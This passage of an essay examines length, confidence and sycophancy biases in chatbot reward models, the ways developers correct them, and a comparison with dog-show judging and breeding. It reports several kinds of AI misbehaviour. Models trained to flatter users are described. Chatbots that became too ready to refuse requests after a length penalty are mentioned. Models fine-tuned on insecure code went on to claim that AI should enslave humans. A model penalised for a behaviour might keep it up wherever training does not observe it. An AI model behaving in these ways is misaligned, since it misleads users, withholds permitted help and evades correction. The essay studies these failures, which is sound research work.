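Style control corrects a ranking after people have voted. A developer who wants the chatbot itself to write shorter answers has to change what training rewards, usually in one of three ways.

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. The developer chooses the amount, which may be larger or smaller than the bias.

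Developers can also rebalance the preference data before training the reward model, as Singhal and colleagues did for length and Bharadwaj and colleagues did for features such as jargon.

Finally, developers can estimate how much a feature adds to the reward and subtract that amount. Suppose a reward model's scores rise by 0.3 on average for every extra 100 tokens. A 400-token answer scores 2.0, and a 200-token answer to the same question scores 1.7. Subtracting 0.3 per 100 tokens leaves the longer answer with 0.8 and the shorter one with 1.1, so the shorter answer now scores higher. The longer answer had led by only 0.3, while an extra 200 tokens raises the score by 0.6 on average.

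Any of these methods can overcorrect, because some answers are long for a good reason. If half of that 0.3 reflects useful detail, subtracting the full 0.3 makes the reward model score detailed answers too low.

### A length penalty and its side effects

In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, ordinary RLHF did not change the stated confidence of a small Llama model. That run was the control for a test of length penalties. The researchers repeated the training with penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, training four copies of the model at each setting. They tested the copies on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that need a written answer, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They also counted how often each copy abandoned a right answer when the user asked whether it was sure.

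| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Abandons a right answer | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The heavier penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but the chatbot became slightly more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. When one of its right answers was compared with one of its wrong ones, it had stated more confidence in the right answer 72% of the time without a penalty and 65% with the heavier penalty.

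Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes hedges, which add words and tend to lower reward model scores. They did not test this directly. The loss of hedges would explain the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, since deleting "I'm not sure" doesn't make an answer wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from the fall in accuracy. It remains unclear why the penalty caused so many more errors.

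The size of the fall in trivia accuracy is also uncertain. Under the heavier penalty, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. That whole range is below the interval for training without a penalty (53% to 58%), so the fall is probably real. With the lighter penalty, the changes were in the same direction but could be due to chance. The experiment covered only one language model, one reward model and one set of training questions.

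Sycophancy did not change significantly. The model already abandoned 65% of its right answers before this training, which left limited room for an increase.

Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty to three larger models in 2025, and a different side effect appeared. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the answers still got worse late in training because the chatbots became too ready to refuse requests. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not measure it against training without the penalty.

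### How one bias replaces another

When a correction reduces one bias, training then optimizes more strongly for some other feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution.

The covariance formula for training shows how this can happen. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed among the base model's answers, and measure both in standard deviations. Let $w_L$ be the reward for one extra unit of length, $w_C$ the reward for one extra unit of confidence, and ρ the correlation between the two features. Then

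$$\text{change in average confidence} = \beta\,(w_C + \rho\, w_L)$$

If hedging makes answers longer, ρ is negative, and a reward for length holds confidence down. Removing that reward lets confidence rise further. With β = 10 and a reward of 0.1 for each feature, setting $w_L$ to zero has these effects, in standard deviations:

| Correlation in the base model's answers | Change in length, before and after correction | Change in confidence, before and after correction |
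|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 → −0.5 | +0.5 → +1.0 |
| 0 | +1.0 → 0 | +1.0 → +1.0 |
| +0.5 | +1.5 → +0.5 | +1.5 → +1.0 |

When the correlation is −0.5, the corrected training shortens answers but doubles the rise in confidence. When it is +0.5, the same correction makes confidence rise less. A length penalty that is too strong makes $w_L$ negative. If it brings $w_L$ to −0.1 and the correlation is −0.5, confidence rises by 1.5 standard deviations, three times as much as with no correction.

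### Why fixed tests miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking that its scores no longer follow length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But every row of the table above uses the same reward model, so the test results would be the same for every row. The rows differ only in the base model, and the test doesn't include the base model's answers.

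Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version of this. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and fixed test, but different base models. The correction improves the answers in two cases and makes them worse in the other two. In one case of each pair, it also increases a second bias. Testers can't distinguish these cases with any score calculated from the fixed answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer. Adding a test of sycophancy or confidence to the fixed set doesn't help.

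Zeyu Huang and colleagues corrected reward scores for length by fitting a curve to reward against length and subtracting it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this correction on five reward models and found that, across answers to many different questions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N chooses among answers to the same question. Within each question, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. The answers chosen after the correction were slightly worse for two of the reward models, slightly better for two and about the same for the fifth.

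Lamparth and colleagues therefore want anyone who proposes a correction to do the following:

- Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two different base models, and examine the answers that result.
- Measure length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, whichever of them the correction targets.
- Measure the quality of the answers by some standard other than the reward.
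- Report how far the correction changes the spread of the scores. Halving every score leaves all the rankings as they were but has the same effect on training as halving β.
- If the answers get worse, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them helps, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing something useful.

Even these checks can only rule out substitution among the features that researchers measure. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. In five, answers got worse in at least one setting, though two of those failures appeared only in the reviewers' own re-tests. Another twelve reported better answers but too little about side effects. None measured confidence in the answers that the corrected training produced, so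 bias substitution could be common or rare.

### Shorter answers that flatter

A longer answer can be less flattering. Lamparth and colleagues reanalysed 14,375 answers that Cheng and colleagues had collected from eight models. The answers responded to Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. After allowing for differences between models and between posts, answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that did not. Perhaps telling people tactfully that they behaved badly takes more words.

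This suggests that a length penalty could encourage flattery, although the penalty experiment found no such effect. The link between length and flattery also depends on how researchers measure flattery. When the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, the length of their written answers was not reliably linked to whether they sided with the writer.

By contrast, Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Beigi and colleagues in which training a model to exploit a reward model's length bias also increased its sycophancy, and vice versa. The evidence is mixed, so it isn't safe to assume that the three complaints about chatbots increase and decrease together, or that fixing one will help with the others.

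### When a correction goes too far

Correcting a bias can also reverse it. This apparently happened to the newer reward models that scored short wrong answers higher than long correct ones in the maths test by Fein and colleagues.

Training can pass such an overcorrection on to a chatbot. When Bu and colleagues rebalanced the WebGPT data, the trained chatbot's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the base model. GPT-4o preferred the answers from ordinary RLHF by 45% to 25%. Rebalancing had worked well for Singhal and colleagues on the Stack data, so the method can succeed or overshoot depending on the data.

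Fein and colleagues tried to repair reward models without retraining them. They recorded a reward model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for concise and padded versions of the same correct answers. They averaged the activity for each version and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with length. They then removed the part of the activity along this direction before the model calculated its score.

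The correction reduced length bias in both kinds of reward model. It lowered the reward for long answers in the old model, which had favoured them, and raised it in the newer models, which had penalised them. Average accuracy on a general test barely changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to maths problems, their choice was correct 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% before.

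The method also worked for hedging. Before the correction, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing a direction associated with hedging reduced this loss. The reward models then tended to score plain statements higher when they could identify the right answer, and hedged ones higher when they couldn't, which is roughly what a developer would want.

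The right strength of correction varied between reward models, so a developer who used one setting for all of them would damage some. Fein and colleagues measured how strongly each reward model's preference for a statement of high confidence correlated with having the answer right. Removing the unwanted direction completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the correlation in the second model stayed at 0.35.

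When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it on 24% to 63% of questions, even though they could identify the right answer without the suggestion. Removing a direction associated with agreement couldn't reduce this sycophancy without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. Users are often right, so a reward model that simply marks down agreement will make new mistakes.

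### Corrections that worked

Some corrections have improved answers without any known side effects. With the rescaled reward that Li and colleagues used, a Qwen3 model's test scores rose while its answers stayed the same length. Shen and colleagues, whose work Lamparth and colleagues review, trained a reward model alongside a much smaller one. The small model could learn little except simple biases such as length, and the researchers discarded it before training the chatbot. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary RLHF about 57% of the time, and the answers were shorter in all six versions of the experiment.

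Sycophancy can also be corrected, at least in small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents search for ways to reduce ten faults, including giving in to a user's mistaken belief and answering confidently without knowing the answer. The agents worked on one fault at a time. They proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

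Each score combined three to five tests of the fault, and a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

The small model used for sycophancy was a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. Nearly all the agents' methods trained it on its own answers, selected or prompted to avoid sycophancy. In the runs that compared versions of the set-up, the full version closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

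These methods changed the chatbot's training directly rather than repairing a reward model, so they show that sycophancy can be reduced, but not that preference judging can be made free of it. Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one fault can worsen another. The ability checks in the single-fault runs would not have revealed that.

They addressed this in a separate experiment by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best method scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This experiment is much closer to the testing that Lamparth and colleagues recommend, although excessive length was not among the ten faults.

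### Instructions for ring judges

Kennel clubs have mainly tried to change what judges reward, and Sweden's club has published some figures on the results. Since 2009 it has sent judges instructions for 46 breeds at risk of exaggeration. The instructions supplement the breed standard with a list of health risks. Judges don't have to follow the advice, but they report on a form whether they saw any of the listed problems.

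The Finnish Kennel Club's *Breed Specific Instructions (BSI)*, an earlier edition of the guide that the Nordic clubs now share, explains why a standard may need such a supplement. Descriptions of typical features can mislead judges and breeders into preferring extreme dogs, even though standards don't prescribe exaggeration.

The instructions seem to have affected judges' decisions. In *The Swedish Kennel Club's Breed Specific Instructions (BSI) Programme*, Bodegård reports results for the 20 breeds the club considered most at risk. Judges gave significantly fewer top gradings than in 2006. The fall had already begun in 2008, after a judges' conference introduced the idea. Disqualifications for reasons other than temperament rose from 27 in 2006 to 101 in 2009, then fell to 52 in 2013. From 2011 the number of top gradings recovered, and the rate at which judges reported the listed problems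 fell from 46% to 42%.

Bodegård thinks exhibitors had started to choose sounder dogs to show, which doesn't mean the breeds had become healthier. Judges still believed that most of the breeds belonged on the list. An owner could leave an extreme dog at home and still breed from it. The next generation can't be judged from the dogs at a show, just as a trained chatbot's writing can't be judged from a fixed set of answers. Bodegård, one of the programme's organisers, says it will take several generations to find out whether breeding has improved. Later studies that measure this are hard to find.

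The current guide, the Nordic Kennel Union's *Breed Specific Instructions (BSI) regarding exaggerations in pedigree dogs* (2023), sets some limits that don't depend on the other dogs in the ring. Judges should consider disqualifying a dog that struggles to breathe while standing still. A Bullmastiff's muzzle should be at least a third of the length of its head. If judges apply these limits, the most extreme dog can lose even when it stands out most.

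### Vets at the ringside

Britain's Kennel Club added a check by someone other than the judge. Its Breed Watch scheme sorts breeds by their visible health risks. In the highest-risk breeds, a vet examines the Best of Breed winner before it can enter the group competition. At the first Crufts with these checks, in 2012, vets stopped six winners from the 15 breeds then covered, according to MRCVSonline's *Crufts BOB veterinary checks stop six*. They included a Bulldog, a Pekingese and a Basset Hound.

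Vets look for eye disease, lameness, skin trouble and distressed breathing, but they are not allowed to fail a dog for its shape alone. The Kennel Club's *Veterinary health checks* gives the example of a short muzzle, which is grounds for failure only if the dog has difficulty breathing. The check can therefore stop a visibly suffering dog, but a judge may still choose the flattest face among the dogs that breathe well enough to pass. That winner could have puppies with even flatter faces, some of which might struggle to breathe.

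The long-term effect is unknown. According to MRCVSonline, Nick Blayney, then chairman of the club's health group, told a veterinary congress that a few dogs had failed and that owners had retired a number of others from showing. Few failures could mean that the breeds are getting healthier, or that owners have learned which dogs not to enter.

The club is still adjusting the scheme. From January 2025 it added French Bulldogs and Basset Hounds to the breeds that need a check and removed Bloodhounds, according to MRCVSonline's *Kennel Club updates its Breed Watch classifications*. It also introduced a health report form that judges of every breed must complete at championship shows. Adding the French Bulldog may do little for the breed, since its breeders now rarely use show winners. Blayney estimated that the club has authority over only about 3% of the dogs that people in Britain acquire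 each year.

### Breeders on overcorrection

Breeders warn about overcorrection too. Lynn Looper, of the Border Terrier Club of America, describes breeds in which heavy bone has become fine, or massive heads have become too refined, because breeders fixed a fault by going to the opposite extreme. She asks judges not to reinforce this by rewarding overcorrected dogs.

Some Swedish judges may have gone too far in another way. According to Bodegård, one drawback of the instructions was that a few judges preferred sounder dogs of poor breed type to dogs of excellent type. The Nordic guide likewise says that a sound dog without breed type does not represent its breed well. Someone who cares mainly about the dogs' health might regard those decisions as an improvement, so whether a correction has gone too far depends on what the judging is for.

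An example from Looper's own breed is closer to bias substitution. Border Terrier breeders once agreed that they needed to fix the dogs' hindquarters, and they succeeded. Several national shows later, they noticed that the front ends had got worse. Looper gives no measurements and doesn't explain the connection. The two features may be genetically linked, as length and confidence can be correlated in a chatbot's answers. Or breeders may have paid so much attention to hindquarters that they stopped selecting for good fronts.

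## Where does the comparison with breeding hold, and where does it fail?

Border Terriers' fronts got worse while breeders fixed their hindquarters, and a chatbot's answers became more confident as they got shorter. These unintended changes look similar but may have different causes, so the comparison needs checking point by point.

### Breeding as a picture of AI training

Writers on AI risk have long argued over which kind of selection AI training resembles. Pessimists often compare it to natural selection, which favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans use contraception. An AI might likewise end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) replied that animal breeding would be a better analogy, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks that people who bred humans for friendliness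 and willingness to accept correction would quite likely get both, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the breeders were careful, in his view, the method might fail only far beyond current human abilities.

Supporters of the breeding analogy point out that people bred dogs to get along with humans, and most breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprompted. Critics point to Bulldogs and Pugs, whose breeders got the faces they wanted but also breathing trouble, because selection controls only the features that somebody checks. Similarly, a tiger's orange coat hides it from deer, which can hardly tell orange from green, but humans see it easily.

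A more general objection is that writers can pick an analogy to suit the conclusion they want. Someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee raised by a family, which may attack its keepers once it grows up, could just as well have chosen a golden retriever. One answer is that the retriever is the more selective choice, since people have domesticated very few species. Another is that people who avoid analogies when discussing future AI may be relying on unstated intuitions. Neither answer matters much here, because researchers can measure exaggeration in present chatbots directly, so the comparison with breeding only has to suggest what to look for.

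Comparisons of preference judging with show judging in particular are hard to find. The closest is You On AI Field Guide's *Training as Artificial Selection*, an unsigned encyclopedia entry that starts from the pigeon fanciers in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to the entry, chatbots flatter because "flattery scored well in human preference comparisons", but it offers no measurements and doesn't discuss shows. Linden (2025) connects the two subjects differently in *ChatGPT's Affirmation of Your Dogs*, a dog-show magazine article complaining that owners upload photographs of their dogs, ask ChatGPT whether the dogs meet the breed standard, and mistake its confidence for accuracy.

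### Ranks and visible features

The two procedures are most alike in reducing many qualities to one result. Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes how a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty and much else into a single number. A ring judge does much the same with height, coat, gait and temperament. Strength in one quality can then make up for weakness in another, so a splendid coat may outweigh a poor gait, and a thorough-looking answer may win despite a mistake.

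The comparison with breeding is closest for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. A single dog show likewise doesn't record the winner's margin, although a dog that wins often will attract more breeders. In full RLHF, the size of the difference in scores also matters.

In both settings, judges also seem to rely on features they can see quickly rather than qualities that take longer to check. A ring judge with two minutes to decide can't X-ray a dog's hips. Raters had time to look things up, yet they missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. The similarity is probably real, but the evidence is much stronger for chatbots. Researchers have compared thousands of winning and losing answers, whereas the claim that taller dogs win is based mainly on the opinions of people who show dogs.

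### Features that move together

Selecting for one feature often changes others. An article on bulldogs in Discover explains that inbreeding only partly accounts for how the breed developed. A single gene can affect several traits, so breeders who select for one also change the others. Geneticists call this a correlated response.

Breeders can estimate how much selecting for one trait will change another. Suppose muzzle length and nostril width each have a heritability of 0.5, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.4. If breeders choose parents whose muzzles are one standard deviation shorter than average, the next generation's muzzles will be shorter by 0.5 standard deviations and its nostrils narrower by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 standard deviations, even if the breeders ignored nostril width.

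The formula for bias substitution in chatbots has the same structure, so this likeness holds well. The links between features in a language model can be more surprising, though. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) cites an experiment by Betley, Tan and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to coding and asserted that AI should enslave humans. That training didn't use preference judging, so the experiment shows only that very different features can be linked.

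Developers also have more control than breeders over the links between traits. A breeder can't easily separate two traits that depend on the same gene, but the correlation between length and hedging is a property of one model's answers to one set of questions, and a developer can change the model or the questions.

### Judges whose taste changes

A feature escalates more easily if judges come to expect more of it. Biologists have a theory of how this could happen in animals that choose their own mates. As Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection* explains, showier males and choosier females appear together in each generation, so the ornament and the preference for it strengthen each other. The process stops when the ornament does the male more harm than good, as when a peacock's tail makes him too easy for predators to see.

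If ring judges' expectations rise, it is because they get used to what they see, as the Borzoi breeders complained, not because they inherit their taste from the dogs. Raters' preferences also drift during labelling and afterwards, according to Lambert's lecture, but they could drift in any direction. Arena's voters gave very high scores to Meta's Llama 3 models, which were more succinct than others of their time, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some users also turned against flattery once they noticed it. So there is little evidence that human raters come to want more and more length or praise.

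The theory fits model judges better. When a chatbot judges its own answers, training changes the answers and the judge together, which is closer to the biologists' runaway process than anything known to happen at a dog show. In one such experiment, the judge came to favour higher grades almost every time after one round of training.

Dogs and chatbots don't face the predators that limit a peacock's tail. An owner and a vet can keep a Bulldog with poor breathing alive, and it can still have puppies if a breeder wants them. A chatbot's developer has a reason to shorten its answers, because every extra token takes computing time and costs money, but flattery costs the developer almost nothing.

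### Chance and speed

In *Models don't get reward*, Sam Ringer compares reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing those that don't. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. Ringer uses the comparison to correct the idea that a model receives rewards and wants more of them.

The comparison with breeding leaves out an important part of training, the gradient, which the algorithm calculates to find how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the result. A breeder needn't know why some dogs sit, and has to wait for useful variation to turn up by chance. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English, as language models do.

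However, the difference is smaller in RLHF than in the earlier training on existing text. The model writes its answers partly at random, and the reward model usually gives each whole answer one number, without identifying the sentence responsible for it. The gradient only shows how to make that answer more or less likely. So developers, like breeders, depend on good results turning up by chance, although they can generate thousands of answers in an hour.

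*Genes did misalignment first* reports that Oly Sourbut has worked out conditions under which gradient descent and natural selection produce the same results. Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula also closely resembles Price's. Despite this objection, the comparison therefore holds for predicting which way a feature will change, but it is a poor guide to how far or how fast.

AI models can change far faster than dog breeds. The St Bernard's skull changed slightly over more than a century, while the Qwen3 model's answers doubled in length in a single training run. This speed also makes mistakes quicker to undo. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while a breeder would need years to correct a mating they regretted. But by then the flattering version had already reached ChatGPT users everywhere, much faster than a breeder's mistake could spread through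 successive litters.

### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it had kept a copy, but breeders generally have no copy of a breed as it used to be. According to Discover, breeders often start from a few dogs with the desired traits and select among their descendants, so the two copies of a gene in a pedigree dog are much more likely to be alike than in a human. Once every dog in a breed carries the same version of a gene, breeders can't recover the lost versions without crossing in dogs from outside the breed.

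So the comparison fails for a single company that keeps its old models. It holds better for the industry as a whole, because new models learn partly from the writing of old ones. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, training a model on an earlier model's output in effect teaches it to be the same kind of character. If the earlier chatbot was wordy or flattering, its successor may be too, even though the developer started from a new base model.

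Filtering the training data may not prevent this. Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* quotes the abstract of an experiment in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as liking owls, wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out all references to it. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models, so it should be strongest within one company's family of models. The abstract doesn't mention wordiness or flattery.

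Variety can shrink in language as well. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that current language models tend to reduce linguistic diversity, at the expense of the many rare words and forms. Unlike lost genes, which old dogs can't preserve, these forms survive in old books, but they might seldom appear in a model's training data if most of it is recent.

### One body, many answers

The most important way the comparison fails is probably that a chatbot can change its behavior with the question and the user, while a Borzoi is the same height for every judge. A chatbot can answer one question in a word and the next in a page, and it can flatter one user while correcting another. This flexibility has both good and bad consequences.

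Developers don't have to choose one compromise for everybody. GPT-5.2 was wordy mainly when a request was vague, so its developers could try to fix that habit and leave its factual answers alone. Dog breeders who want two body types have to keep separate lines, such as the show and working lines of the German Shepherd.

Like breeders, AI companies sometimes keep separate lines. Meta's Llama 4 had one version for Arena's voters and another for download. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that the released version "actually has no tuning for that at all".

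Flexible behaviour, however, is hard to inspect. A dog's height can be measured once and will be the same at every show, but a chatbot test covers only the questions it includes. An average can also hide opposite changes, as it did for sycophancy in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues.

Nicholas Andresen makes a related objection to the breeding analogy. Penalising a model's behaviour is not like removing a trait from a gene pool, because the model may still be capable of the behaviour. Andresen illustrates this with the difference between breeding dogs and conditioning them. A dog scolded for lying on the sofa may learn only to stay off it while the owner is at home. Similarly, a chatbot penalised for flattery might stop only in the situations its training covered.

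### Who bears the harm

An exaggerated breed feature mainly harms the dog, while the people who prefer the feature may lose little beyond the vet's bills. With chatbots, the person who prefers the flattering answer is often the one it misleads. Sometimes the answer also harms a third party, such as a friend who is owed an apology and doesn't get one.

This changes the argument for intervening. People can argue against breeding dogs that struggle to breathe without showing that buyers are mistaken about what they like, but anyone who wants a less flattering chatbot has to tell users that they would be better off without something they enjoy. Some of GPT-4o's users objected strongly to that. Cheng and colleagues still think the harm justifies intervention. They describe sycophancy as a risk to society and call for ways to hold developers accountable for it.

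Exaggeration is also harder to define in AI answers than in dogs. A vet can grade a dog's breathing, but one answer may be too long for some readers and too short for others.

### Written ideals

AI developers have an equivalent of breed standards. *How we teach AI models* explains that developers write down how they want a model to behave, in a document called a specification, a set of principles or a constitution, and use it to guide training and testing.

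The two best-known written standards for AI behaviour changed in 2026. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January, explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the old one listed separate principles. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, it keeps firm rules only for some especially high-stakes cases. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

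Kennel clubs worried about exaggeration have moved in the opposite direction, towards fixed limits such as the Nordic minimum for the length of a Bullmastiff's muzzle. Both choices make sense, because a numerical limit suits an animal with one body, but no maximum answer length would suit every question people ask a chatbot. The drawback of relying on judgement is that somebody has to interpret the document, and a vague breed standard has the same weakness.

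Still, even a rule that judges often forget can offset a slight preference for flattery. Suppose judges choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, and a new rule tells them to reject any answer that flatters. If they remember the rule in a random one-sixth of comparisons, the flattering answer wins five-sixths of 60%, or 50%, and training no longer favours it. A model judge that picks flattery 80% of the time would need to apply the rule in three comparisons out of eight to bring that down to 50%. A maximum height for a dog breed, by contrast, stops breeders at the limit but doesn't discourage them from approaching it.

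Chatbots have another advantage here, because developers can train a model directly on its written standard, whereas a breed standard affects dogs only through the people who judge and mate them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, notes that a language model has to learn what people mean by words like "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early, from the human writing it first trains on. Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape what the model tries to do, but accepts that a model could understand honesty without caring about it.

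*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a developer can't reliably give an AI the intended goal, however good the specification, because written goals only approximate what people want and training only approximates the written goal. Strong optimisation can then turn small gaps into serious failures. The same reasoning suggests that a better breed standard would help but not be enough if judges and breeders kept selecting hard for whatever won.

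### Tests of function

A working trial tests whether a dog can do a job, such as finding shot birds or pulling a sled. A dog whose body is too heavy or whose face is too short should do badly, however impressive it looks. Breeders of some dogs, such as Labradors in Britain, already breed heavily from field champions.

The equivalent for a chatbot is a task with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem. If a program checks only the result, flattery and a confident tone don't raise the score. But such a check doesn't directly penalise excess. In the maths experiment by Li and colleagues, a model's output on one test got longer without becoming more accurate.

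Selecting for performance can also go wrong. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* describes breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. In another example, selecting insects for small populations led them to eat each other's larvae instead of having fewer young. The optimist answers that such results surprise only people who haven't thought about what they are selecting for. A hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours by bullying them, so the breeders were wrong to compare hens within a coop. Selecting whole coops by their total eggs would have put the bullies at a disadvantage.

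Checkable tasks for AI need the same care. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that rankings based on fixed tasks are often vulnerable to contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data. A model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers, without being any better at the job.

The larger limitation is that most pet dogs have no job to test, and many questions to chatbots have no single right answer. Vets have partly solved this problem for pets with a three-minute run, which shows whether a dog can breathe well enough for an ordinary life.

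Developers could test explanations in a similar way, by measuring what readers learn from them. One group could study a model's short answers from before RLHF, another could study its longer answers from after, and both could take the same quiz. If the groups did equally well, readers learned nothing from the extra length that the quiz could detect, whichever version they preferred.
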